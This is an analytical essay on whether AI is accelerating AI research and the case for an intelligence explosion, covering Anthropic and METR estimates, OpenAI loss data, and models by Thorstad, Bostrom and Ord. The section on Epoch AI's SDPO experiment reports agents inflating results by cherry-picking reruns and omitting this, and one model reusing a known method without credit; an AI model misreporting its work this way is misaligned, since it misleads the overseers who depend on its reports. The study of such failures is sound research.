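Because the task is the same each time, this test compares how well successive models make improvements. It shows that Claude's ability to improve one kind of research tool rose enormously in under a year, but not how much of that rise Claude caused, since people also worked on each new model. Anthropic also couldn't expect to train its largest models 52 times faster, because its engineers have presumably already found most of the easy speedups in their training code.

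Anthropic also gave a team of Claude agents an open research problem, which was how well a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. The company measured success as

(result − floor) / (ceiling − floor),

where the floor is the weak model's own performance and the ceiling is what the strong model achieves when it trains on correct answers. If the floor were 60 points and the ceiling 80, a result of 70 would count as 50%. Two human researchers reached 23% in about a week. The agents reached 97% after a combined 800 hours of work, using about $18,000 of computing. They designed all the experiments themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

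The company has also tested research judgement. It found 129 moments in real work sessions when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, showed several models the work up to that point, and asked each what it would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model's suggestion was better than the researcher's choice. It preferred Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion 51% of the time in November 2025 and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time in April 2026.

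Since Anthropic picked moments when people had chosen badly, the 64% figure doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than its researchers. The rise from 51% to 64% is more interesting, because METR's finding that models are bad at open-ended tasks didn't show whether they were improving. But with only 129 cases, chance could shift each figure by several points, and a Claude judge might prefer a newer Claude's suggestions for reasons unrelated to research.

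Fortune's *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026) reported that, by September 2026, Anthropic said Claude led 26% of its model research and development. "Led" means that Claude could complete most of a task from a general instruction, under human supervision. That is a large share of the work on a successor, but it doesn't measure Claude's share of the progress. If the other 74% includes most of the important decisions, Claude's contribution to that progress could be much smaller than a quarter.

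### METR's estimate

Anthropic let METR, an outside organization, examine whether its research had sped up, and METR published the results in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment for 11 weeks. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing, staff numbers and the use of AI. The fullest summary of the figures is Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

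The main estimate relies on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index of model capability. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

| How METR made the comparison | Later rate divided by earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 |
| 95% confidence interval for the main estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 |
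| Range across other reasonable ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 |

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but said it wouldn't be surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Including other developers' models gave a lower result, for which METR offered at least two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are.

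The estimate also depends on models that the public can't use. Mowshowitz (2026) says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the scores of Anthropic's internal models rule out a single jump with the Mythos model as the explanation for the acceleration, though someone who looked only at released models could explain it that way.

Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the report, and METR could disclose that it had done so. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, explaining that it could help other AI developers. The public has the conclusions and the benchmark analysis but has to trust METR about the rest. METR adds that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter.

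Salvaggio describes the report as "commissioned by Anthropic" and points out that the company was about to go public. METR says it took no payment, though it used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse data. A company about to go public could gain from a reputation for rapid progress, but Anthropic's own public claim was lower than METR's. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic's August risk report said AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

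Anthropic's safety policy uses the factor of two as a warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

### How much of the acceleration came from AI

Progress could have doubled in speed for reasons unrelated to Claude. The most obvious is that Anthropic had started to increase its training compute faster, but Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR was confident this didn't explain the acceleration. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration at the time of the assessment, and that other factors were probably more important in late 2025. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9, then without AI, Anthropic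 would have been improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before.

METR says that share is substantially uncertain. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, says the reasons for the judgement were among the material Anthropic removed. The 80% figure is therefore the opinion of people who saw the evidence, and outsiders cannot check it.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much faster researchers would have to work to double the speed of progress. She counts two sources of progress, better algorithms and more training compute. If algorithms provided between half and two-thirds of the earlier growth, and compute kept growing as before, algorithms would have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast for the total to double. Researchers also need compute for their experiments as well as time to think. Under a simple assumption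 that gives the two equal importance, making researchers four times as fast only doubles the rate at which they improve algorithms. Allowing for uncertainty about how much AI contributed, she estimates that AI must have made researchers four to nine times as fast.

Cotra raises this to perhaps ten, because researchers who work faster also use up the easier discoveries faster. Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about twelve. The agreement is encouraging, but both numbers are rough. Cotra's estimate could be much higher or lower with different assumptions, and the staff's figure is the kind of self-report that METR had criticised in May.

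The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, offers an explanation for Anthropic's faster progress in late 2025 that doesn't involve AI assistance. In 2024, the best models' scores on the Epoch index began to rise about twice as fast, almost entirely because of OpenAI, which had begun to train models to reason at length before answering. The scores of Anthropic's models didn't begin to rise faster until late 2025, when their rate of improvement increased by about the same factor. Nobody credited AI agents with OpenAI's acceleration, since agents weren't good enough in 2024. Perhaps Anthropic got the same benefit from the same kind of training a year later.

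This explanation fits the public scores at least as well as METR's, and it fits METR's view that other factors mattered in late 2025. A new training method should speed up progress once, after which it would continue steadily at the new rate, whereas help from ever better AI systems could make progress keep speeding up. A year of noisy scores is too short to distinguish these patterns. Anthropic could get a more direct answer by randomly selecting some research projects for people to do without Claude and comparing how long they took.

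### The sudden fall in OpenAI's loss

The pretraining losses that OpenAI published in November 2026 are a different kind of evidence. Pachocki writes that the figures help competitors see where OpenAI stands, but that the need for shared safety measures was more urgent. According to overfeed.news, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and recent models are below 0.8. This means the typical probability that a model gives to the correct next token rose from about 37% to about 45%.

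The yearly rates Cotra and Denain calculated mean that the loss has fallen 7.1 times faster since February 2026 than before. The typical probability of the correct token grew by about 2% of its value each year at the earlier rate, and by about 17% at the later rate. Scaling laws would lead us to expect a slowdown.

This contradicts a claim from only a year earlier. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, published a graph of AI progress from 2012 to 2025 and said that it showed "no break or acceleration indicative of autonomous self-improvement". El Louadi calculated the line labelled "observed" by applying a scaling law to the growth of training compute, rather than using measured losses. A line calculated this way would have stayed smooth whatever researchers or AI systems had discovered, because a better algorithm lowers the loss without using more compute.

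OpenAI's measurements suggest that El Louadi was nonetheless about right for the years he covered, since the company's loss fell slowly until early 2026. But that steady trend was a poor guide to what came next. He also argued that research was yielding diminishing returns, because annual spending had grown from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion while yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, had shrunk from 16.1 points to 3.6. But gains on any test shrink as scores approach 100%, so the decline reflects the test's ceiling more than a slowdown in AI.

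Something other than AI systems may have caused the acceleration. *gw's Shortform* (2026) suggests that OpenAI had trouble scaling up pretraining for about two years and then solved its problems. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from around March 2026 as the product of two years of research. On this account, the company applied two years of human discoveries at once, then used compute it hadn't previously been able to use well. The loss would fall suddenly even though the discoveries had come at an ordinary pace.

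This explanation accounts for the timing, and gw reasonably calls it the hypothesis to beat. It also seems to fit OpenAI's statement that an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining, like the one AI had brought to mathematics, could conceivably come as soon as 2027. OpenAI would be unlikely to describe such advances as a future possibility if AI had already caused most of the drop in 2026. AI may still have contributed, perhaps by helping engineers find the problems sooner, but we can't determine how much from the losses.

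The fall in OpenAI's loss departs from its earlier trend, but two indices of general capability still follow theirs, according to a METR research note described in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR suggests that this is because models differ in how well they use a long output. A model solving a hard problem may write thousands of tokens of reasoning, so it could become much better at predicting each token without making equally good use of the extra reasoning. METR presents this as a hypothesis and says it has reviewed the note less thoroughly than its usual reports.

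The evidence from OpenAI and the evidence from Anthropic therefore support each other less than it first appears. Anthropic's acceleration is in benchmark scores, while OpenAI's recent acceleration is in prediction. Kaplan has also published Anthropic's loss curve, which falls over time too. If AI were speeding up every part of AI research, we would expect both companies to show both kinds of acceleration eventually.

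### Two experiments in which agents failed

Companies' records mix the work of people and AI. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI tried to separate the two by testing whether an agent working alone could match a recent human discovery. The discovery was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method of training a pretrained model in which it learns from its own earlier mistakes. Epoch AI used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, neither of which had seen the paper that introduced SDPO.

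Each model got 3,000 GPU-hours, a strong existing method to beat, and no internet access. It had to devise a new method, write the code, run the experiments and choose what to try next. Epoch AI then compared its gain with SDPO's.

GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but it made training much slower. When Epoch AI compared the methods after similar amounts of training time, the figure fell to 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods the model had access to. Claude Fable 5's method brought no real improvement.

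Both models reported better results than they had achieved. They repeatedly did nearly identical training runs, which makes a useless method look good because scores vary by chance. If the scores have a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 points above the true value. Claude Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", so it evidently had the information to see the problem. Its final write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol's didn't mention them at all.

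This is a serious problem for self-improvement, because a system that selects changes by their scores will keep useless changes if their scores are inflated. A person can catch inflated scores by checking every result, as Epoch AI did, but then the agents save less human work.

The SDPO paper was probably in the training data of two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. They did better but didn't match the paper's results. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by rebuilding part of SDPO without mentioning it. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO, got several bad results and abandoned the attempt. These models had the idea and still had trouble making it work, so a lack of ideas can't be the only obstacle.

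The experiment concerns a single discovery, and a different one might have been easier. Owen and Bye also say that recent models score far better than models would have a year earlier. Still, the result contrasts with Anthropic's project, in which agents beat the human researchers by a wide margin. Both tasks had a numerical score, so a clear target evidently isn't enough for success. Part of the difference may be how much time and computing each attempt takes. An agent speeding up a small program can try a change and time it almost immediately, whereas testing a new training method means training a model, and 3,000 hours of computing allows only a limited number of attempts.

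In an experiment published in July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues gave agents an even less specific goal. They took two research questions from unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, so the agents couldn't have read the answers. The agents had to decide what evidence would answer each question, run the experiments and interpret the results. The papers' authors then judged the agents' work. The agents managed all of the engineering, but the authors rejected both results.

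According to Salvaggio, the agents didn't respond to feedback or change course when an approach was clearly failing. Kirgis and colleagues concluded that agents can't "hill-climb" their way to a good set of hypotheses. Hill-climbing means making small changes and keeping those that raise a score, much as the Darwin Gödel Machine does. It doesn't help when an agent needs to start again with a different experiment, because small changes to a bad experiment won't produce one.

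Two questions are too few to estimate how often agents fail at such work, and the judges may have been less receptive to another approach because they knew how they had approached the problem themselves. But the failure is consistent with Anthropic's description of its own models as far weaker at choosing goals than at pursuing them. Anthropic argues, however, that most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that great new ideas arrive years apart. If so, AI systems could greatly speed up research before they learn to choose good questions.

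### Whose self-improvement it is

Salvaggio's question about what the "self" is becomes an objection here, because these systems rely on outside signals to determine what counts as better. The Darwin Gödel Machine used a benchmark, and Anthropic's research project used a scoring rule that people had written. Salvaggio compares a closed loop to a microphone placed too near its own loudspeaker, where the sound feeds back until it becomes a screech. He argues that agents with the same training will tend to settle on the same tasks and ideas unless something adds variety.

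The objection is strong against the idea that a model could improve forever by itself. It fits the evidence that Self-Refine's gains level off quickly and that copies of one model lack variety. It is weaker against the idea that AI speeds up its own development, because a feedback loop can include people. Engineers have long used computers to design better computers, and this is a feedback loop even though no computer has ever designed one alone. Similarly, Claude helps Anthropic's staff build a better Claude, which helps them more with the next one.

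Whether this counts as recursive self-improvement depends on the definition. Under any definition, how fast people can work limits how fast the models improve. Anthropic expects human review to slow its progress if Claude comes to write code faster than people can check it.

Including the company in the "self" makes the claim easier to satisfy but harder to test. A company also improves its models by hiring people, buying chips and raising money. If a better Claude brings in more customers, and their payments buy more chips for training the next Claude, that is a feedback loop too, even if Claude is no better at research. To find out whether AI is improving AI in the way Good described, researchers have to separate what the models contribute to research from what the money contributes.

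## Whether each gain makes the next one easier

If each generation of AI is 10% better at AI research than the last, research ability passes 100 times its starting level after 49 generations. If the first gain is 10% but each later gain is half the one before, research ability levels off at about 1.21 times its starting level.

| Generation | Gain of 10% every time | Gain halves every time |
|---|---|---|
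| 1 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 1.21 | 1.16 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 1.18 |
| 10 | 2.59 | 1.21 |
| 49 | 107 | 1.21 |

Both sequences are recursive self-improvement, because every system builds a successor that is better at research, but only the first leads to an explosion. In the second, each system makes a smaller improvement than its maker did, despite being a better researcher, because the remaining improvements are harder to find. After two generations the totals are 1.21 and 1.16, so a noisy measurement might not distinguish them.

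### Turing and the average person

Chalmers's proportionality thesis implies steady or growing gains. He thought a 10% rise in intelligence would probably bring breakthroughs that made the next rise larger than 10%. In support, he offered only a comparison between Alan Turing and an average person. He suggested that the two differ relatively little in design ability, but Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing of importance.

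Thorstad objects that this is one observation from one moment in history, so it can't show that the thesis will keep holding as systems improve. It also comes from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so a sceptic can accept that returns were high then and still expect them to fall.

He also thinks Chalmers confuses intelligence with design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing intelligent systems. Chalmers could talk about design ability throughout, as he does when he replaces intelligence with a self-amplifying capacity. But then the example would have to show that Turing's machines were good designers, and it isn't obvious that they could design anything. It also isn't obvious that Turing was only slightly better at design than an average person, since his computer is good evidence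 that he was much better.

Both objections succeed. The example also contains no quantities. Its results are "a computer" and "nothing of importance", so it is impossible to tell whether the difference between them was proportionate to the difference between the designers. The proportionality thesis may be true, but this example gives very little reason to believe it.

### How improbable an explosion is to begin with

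Thorstad's wider case starts from how much growth an explosion requires. At 2% a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold. If it doubled every two years, it would take 20 years. Supporters often have much faster growth in mind, and in one of Bostrom's models intelligence approaches infinity in 18 months. Thorstad calls such claims extraordinary, meaning that one should consider them unlikely before looking at the specific evidence. He thinks it "should be uncontroversial" that they are false, though he admits that others may disagree.

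The choice of prior matters a great deal. If a piece of evidence is 20 times as likely to turn up when an explosion is coming as when it isn't, it would raise a prior of 1% to 17%, but a prior of 20% to 83%. Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) suggests that different starting beliefs may be why the two groups remain far apart even when they have an incentive to find common ground.

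One reply to Thorstad is that accelerating growth has happened before. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, by the philosopher Toby Ord, cites the economist Michael Kremer, who found that over the past million years the human population's percentage growth rate was roughly proportional to its size. Kremer's equations, in which population and technology each help the other grow, produce hyperbolic growth, which would reach infinity at a definite date.

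Thorstad uses population growth as a warning. The world's population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a well-known model from 1960 implied that it would become infinite by 2026. But growth slowed, and the United Nations projected in 2019 that the population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100. Accelerating growth can therefore last a very long time and can also end well before a formula predicts, but this doesn't establish what the prior for AI should be.

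The prior also depends on which claim we are assessing. The claim that AI will reach near-infinite intelligence within 18 months deserves a low prior. The claim that AI research would speed up greatly if companies could run 100,000 tireless researchers is much less extraordinary, and that speedup might be enough to take AI far beyond the human level. And since Thorstad grants that machines may approach human intelligence, the relevant probability is that of an explosion given that they do, which can't be lower than the probability that both happen and may be much higher.

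Experts do not agree that the claim is false, either. Stan (2026) reports in *The window for action may close* that Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic have warned that automating AI research could trigger an intelligence explosion. They said only that this could happen, so their warning is weak evidence that it will. But the warning is a good reason not to start with a prior so low that no realistic evidence could overcome it.

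### Harder discoveries and physical limits

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked. The first fish are near the surface and easy to catch, but later ones take hours, then days, then weeks. In the 1950s, each billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty new drugs approved in the United States, but by the 2000s it produced less than one. Between 1971 and 1991, developed countries increased their spending on agricultural research by over 60%, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%.

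Thorstad's most relevant example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Between 1971 and 2014, the research effort needed to sustain this rate rose eighteenfold. He expects AI systems that do research to have the same trouble, because the difficulty comes from the problem and not from whoever is working on it. He concedes that they would avoid one cause of the decline in research productivity: people have to learn more and more before they can contribute anything new.

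The cause of the decline is disputed. According to *What Does It Mean for Science to Slow Down?* (Ritter, 2026), the White House science office appears to blame problems at American funding agencies and universities, while many economists think that discoveries have become harder to make. AI systems working inside a company would avoid the problems at funding agencies, but they would still face harder discoveries. The chip industry's experience supports the economists' explanation, since companies do much of the industry's research themselves.

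However, harder discoveries don't always slow progress. Chips kept improving at the same rate for four decades because research effort grew fast enough to make up for the difficulty. That effort came from people hiring researchers and spending money, whereas in an intelligence explosion it would come from better AI. Thorstad acknowledges that many arguments for an explosion already account for falling research productivity.

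He also points to bottlenecks of the kind Amdahl's law describes, since nobody can make mining, factory building and power generation thousands of times faster overnight. But these steps matter less for software than for chips. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent AI research from accelerating further over the next year. This finding doesn't rule out bottlenecks that appear only after several years of faster progress.

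Physical limits will eventually matter. Thorstad notes that the best transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, that chips overheat if transistors are packed too densely, and that new factories cost billions of dollars. These limits constrain hardware much more than algorithms. Algorithms have limits too, but if those are far above the human level, an intelligence explosion could still make AI far more capable than humans.

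Ord lists several limits that could stop progress. There may be a best possible silicon chip or a best possible neural network, and either might fall well short of what other designs could achieve. Training data may lack information that people never put into words. A process that began with today's methods could therefore accelerate for a while and then stop far below the limits of intelligence. People who imagine that every explosion ends in a nearly omniscient machine overlook this possibility, as do people who treat any limit as proof against an explosion.

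### Thirty-three million times more intelligent

Thorstad's last reason for doubt is that intelligence seems to grow more slowly than the resources used to produce it. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence rose in proportion to hardware, computers would have become about 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years. Thorstad expects many readers to find this implausible. Anyone who accepts it has to explain what kind of intelligence could have grown that much, and why more of it would bring proportionately better design. If intelligence grows more slowly than hardware, exponential growth in intelligence requires hardware to grow faster than exponentially.

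The example is a good answer to anyone who treats transistor counts as a measure of intelligence. But that 33-million-fold rise is only about 25 doublings, so computers have gained only 25 points on a scale that adds a point for each doubling. Whether the gain sounds absurd therefore depends on the scale. The chess and Go ratings that Thorstad also relies on have the same problem.

Thorstad invites anyone who dislikes his measures to suggest one that shows exponential improvement. Time horizons are a candidate, since they have grown exponentially or perhaps faster in METR's tests. But Ord warns against reading too much into them. If a system stopped making mistakes on one range of computer tasks, its time horizon would become infinite, but it might still lack creativity or the ability to learn from a few examples.

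Hardware is also only one of the things researchers improve. The proportionality thesis is about how the ability to design AI depends on intelligence, not how intelligence depends on transistor count. A post from Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, considers what would happen if design followed the pattern of chess, where each doubling of computing power adds about the same number of rating points. Intelligence would then improve at a rate proportional to its own logarithm. A machine with a score of 1,024 would improve only ten times as fast as one with a score of 2, and growth would be barely faster than linear.

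According to the post, this kind of diminishing return is very plausible for machine design, but we can't know for sure. Its plausibility is enough to cast doubt on Good's "unquestionably", but it doesn't make the slow case likely, because designing an AI system may be quite unlike searching through chess moves.

### Bostrom's ratio

Bostrom expresses the question as a fraction:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance.

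Optimisation power is the design effort going into a system, adjusted for the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort it takes to raise the system's intelligence by one unit. If the system does all the design work itself, and its optimisation power is proportional to its intelligence *I*, whether its growth speeds up or slows down depends on how recalcitrance changes as *I* rises. In the table, intelligence starts at 1 and initially rises by 0.1 a month.

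| Recalcitrance | Time to double | Time to grow a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|
| Falls in proportion to 1/*I* | 5 months | 9.9 months |
| Stays constant | 6.9 months | 3.8 years |
| Rises in proportion to *I* | 10 months | 83 years |
| Rises in proportion to *I*² | 15 months | 4,166 years |

Intelligence becomes infinite after ten months if recalcitrance falls, grows exponentially if recalcitrance is constant, and grows linearly if recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence. The times to the first doubling differ only threefold, but a hundredfold rise takes less than a year in one case and thousands of years in another. Early progress is therefore weak evidence of which case we are in.

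Bostrom gives several reasons to expect low recalcitrance, meaning that a system's intelligence would be easy to increase. Researchers could rapidly simplify the first brain emulation, a system could read the entire Library of Congress, hardware could improve, or a single clever insight could make a system superintelligent. Thorstad replies that the first three are plausible but wouldn't bring large gains for long. For instance, humanity already has the Library of Congress, and it has helped us only to a limited extent. He thinks that hoping for a single decisive insight just restates the conclusion. This objection is fair because Bostrom would need evidence that such an insight exists and that someone is likely to find it.

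Bostrom appeals to history to argue for falling recalcitrance, meaning that a system becomes easier to improve. If designers applied roughly constant effort while capacity doubled every 18 months, each additional unit of capacity must have taken less effort than the last. Thorstad answers that effort on chips rose eighteenfold and that intelligence didn't double whenever hardware did.

The eighteenfold rise in effort weakens Bostrom's argument less than it seems to. Doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014 multiplies both the number of transistors on a chip and the number added each year by about three million. Effort grew only eighteenfold, so each extra transistor took far less effort in 2014 than in 1971, although each doubling took eighteen times as much. Recalcitrance therefore fell if a unit of intelligence is like a transistor, but rose if it is like a doubling. Thorstad's point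 that intelligence may not keep pace with hardware is the stronger objection, but neither he nor Bostrom has a measure of intelligence that could settle it.

### Why returns above 1 matter

Economists avoid part of this problem by studying the efficiency of AI software, or how much useful work a system gets out of a given amount of compute. They define the returns to research, *r*, as the number of times efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Efficiency and research effort both have natural scales, and the definition of *r* doesn't involve intelligence.

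Suppose that AI systems do all the research and the number of chips stays fixed. Doubling the software's efficiency then doubles the number of AI researchers the chips can run. But the next doubling needs more work than the last. If *r* is above 1, the research workforce grows faster than the work needed per doubling, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the previous one. The table is based on a first doubling that takes a year.

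| *r* | Second doubling | Third doubling | Ten doublings in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 24 months | 48 months | 1,023 years |
| 0.8 | 14 months | 17 months | 25 years |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 11 months | 10 months | 6 years |
| 2 | 8.5 months | 6 months | 3.3 years |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient. Discoveries get harder in every row, including the last, where each doubling takes about 41% more work than the one before. Thorstad's evidence that ideas get harder to find is therefore compatible with an explosion, and he needs evidence that they get harder quickly enough to prevent one. The table also shows that the change at 1 is less abrupt than discussions of it suggest, since progress at 0.8 is still fast for the first few years.

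Ord explains how economists split the same condition into two parts. Twice as many researchers usually make less than twice as much progress, because they duplicate each other's work. Each doubling of efficiency also makes the next doubling harder. If doubling the number of researchers makes progress 1.5 times as fast, progress accelerates when each doubling of efficiency makes the next less than 1.5 times as hard, and slows down if that factor is above 1.5.

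Moore's law provides a rough example of the calculation. From 1971 to 2014, transistor counts doubled about 21.5 times, while yearly research effort rose eighteenfold, or about 4.2 doublings. That is about five doublings of output for each doubling of effort. Thorstad presents this field as a prime example of falling research productivity, yet its ratio is far above 1. The additional transistors weren't doing the research, so progress didn't explode. AI systems that do research could change that, although they would still have to wait for factories.

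### Estimates for AI software

The efficiency of software is harder to measure than the number of transistors on a chip. *From AGI to ASI* estimates algorithmic gains at threefold a year, or 1.58 doublings, while the Rosetta Stone estimate is sixfold, or 2.58 doublings. If research effort had quadrupled every year, a hypothetical rate equal to two doublings, *r* would be about 0.8 on the lower estimate and 1.3 on the higher one. Two respectable estimates of the same progress can therefore put *r* on opposite sides of the threshold.

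*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a more detailed model that separates progress in capability, which lets AI take over a larger share of research tasks, from progress in efficiency, which lets it get more done with the same compute on tasks it can already do. With human labour and compute fixed, the model produces an explosion only if both kinds of progress are fast enough, and a surplus of one can't make up for a lack of the other. This is reasonable, because a system that can do only half the job leaves the other half to people, however efficient it is.

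Tadepalli estimates from data on recent AI progress that capability is probably improving fast enough, but that efficiency is "on the knife-edge". Tadepalli also ran many simulations with different plausible values for the unknown quantities, and 49% ended in an explosion. Uncertainty about how fast efficiency is improving accounted for 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome.

The 49% figure is a rough estimate. The simulations depend on the model's assumptions, including that past rates of progress will continue, and a modest change in the estimate for efficiency could move the result a long way in either direction. But the figure does count against the claim that current data clearly favour or clearly exclude an explosion.

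Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, reports that the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found AI progress accelerating, but each unit of progress costing more than the last. They conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an explosion less likely. This is some evidence for a lower *r*, but a rising cost per unit of progress doesn't by itself mean that *r* is below 1, as Moore's law shows.

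### Whether more researchers can replace compute

Research effort combines thinking with experiments, and experiments need compute. If AI systems multiply the amount of thinking by a hundred while the number of chips stays the same, how much does research speed up? Economists often answer this kind of question with a formula such as

output = (½*T*^ρ + ½*C*^ρ)^(1/ρ),

where *T* is thinking, *C* is compute for experiments, and both start at 1. The number ρ sets how easily one can replace the other. When ρ is zero, the formula becomes √(*TC*).

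| How easily thinking replaces compute | ρ | Output with 100 times the thinking | Output with unlimited thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easily | 0.5 | 30 | No limit |
| Moderately | 0 | 10 | No limit |
| With difficulty | −1 | 1.98 | 2 |

In the bottom row, an unlimited supply of perfect researchers would only double the rate of progress. With fixed compute, there would be no explosion no matter how good the ideas were. Cotra assumes the middle row when estimating how much AI has sped up Anthropic's researchers.

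Those who expect thinking to replace compute can point out that better researchers choose better experiments, stop failing ones sooner and find smaller tests that answer the same question. More efficient software also lets the same chips run more experiments, so the number of chips doesn't fix the number of experiments. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Smith quotes, argues that AI research resembles mathematics, which AI has recently become very good at. He says that researchers in both fields can check their answers, and that someone persistent could make many discoveries by connecting ideas from neighbouring areas.

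The comparison with mathematics is weakest when progress depends heavily on compute. A computer can check a formal proof with little compute, but testing a new training method requires training models with it, and a method that helps a small model may not help a large one. If researchers can't avoid large experiments, having a hundred times as many ideas will mostly mean that more ideas are waiting for chips to test them.

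Past progress doesn't easily show whether each gain makes the next one easier, because AI companies have expanded their research staff and their compute at the same time. A company could learn more by giving some research teams extra compute and others extra AI assistance, then comparing how much each group improved a training method.

Even if compute turns out to be essential, the need for it would limit the speed of an explosion but not necessarily prevent one. AI systems could help design chips, build factories and earn the money to pay for them. Growth that depends on new factories would probably take years instead of weeks, giving people far more time to respond.

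### Generation time

When *r* is above 1, the equations predict that efficiency will become infinite at a definite date, which appears on a graph as a vertical asymptote. Hardly anyone expects this literally, but many writers have treated it as the natural course of an explosion until something stops it. In August 2026, Ord showed that the prediction depends on ignoring the time each cycle of the feedback loop takes.

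In the usual equations, every small gain immediately helps with the next. In practice, a new model can't help build its successor until developers have finished training it. Ord calls the time taken by one cycle of improvement the "generation time".

Suppose that each generation takes three months and raises a system's ability from *A* to *A* + *A*². Starting from 1, ability rises to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then over three million, and it passes ten trillion after 18 months, but it is finite at every date. If ability instead grew continuously, at a rate of *A*² per three months, it would become infinite after three months.

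Now suppose that each generation adds just 1 to the system's ability but takes half as long as the one before, with the first again taking three months. Infinitely many generations would fit into six months, so ability would pass every finite level within that time. A vertical asymptote therefore requires shorter generations but not bigger gains.

Ord states the exact condition as a theorem. If *T*ₙ is the length of the *n*th generation, growth has a vertical asymptote only when

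*T*₁ + *T*₂ + *T*₃ + … is finite,

and the gains in ability add up without limit. It isn't enough for generation times to approach zero. Generations of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on get as short as you like, but their total length has no limit, so there is never a date by which infinitely many have passed.

The generation time of a whole AI system is unlikely to get close to zero. Designing a successor to the machines that print today's chips takes decades, and improving pretraining takes months. An agent can revise the code around itself in seconds, but those revisions soon stop helping if nobody improves the underlying model. Ord therefore thinks that growth towards an asymptote is harder to achieve than the economic models suggest.

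This leaves much room for growth that is faster than exponential. If ability grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next, 30% in the month after that and so on, it would rise about 310-fold in a year, compared with threefold at a steady 10% a month, but it would never approach a vertical asymptote. Falling doubling times don't imply an asymptote, because only generation times determine whether there can be one. A loop that doubles ability in one month has the same doubling time as a loop that quadruples it in two, but its generation time is half as long.

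Ord thinks an intelligence explosion might go through several phases. Progress would at first be exponential, at the speed of human research. It would become faster than exponential as AI took over the work and shortened each generation. Once generations could get no shorter, progress would be exponential again, at a much higher rate than at first, and it would finally level off near some ceiling.

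This result supports Thorstad's doubts about hyperbolic growth but weakens the argument he bases on them, since an explosion doesn't need to be hyperbolic. Ord also shows that an estimate of *r* over a limited range can't confirm or rule out an asymptote, because faster growth in one range can make up for slow growth in another. He still counts high measured returns as some evidence for explosive growth, and suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report their generation times.

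### Naam's case for diminishing returns

The technology writer and novelist Ramez Naam accepts that AI is already helping to improve itself, and he expects it to progress incredibly fast compared with nearly any other technology. But in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) estimates that the feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. If a self-sustaining loop has a strength of 1, his estimate puts the current loop between 0.1 and 0.2.

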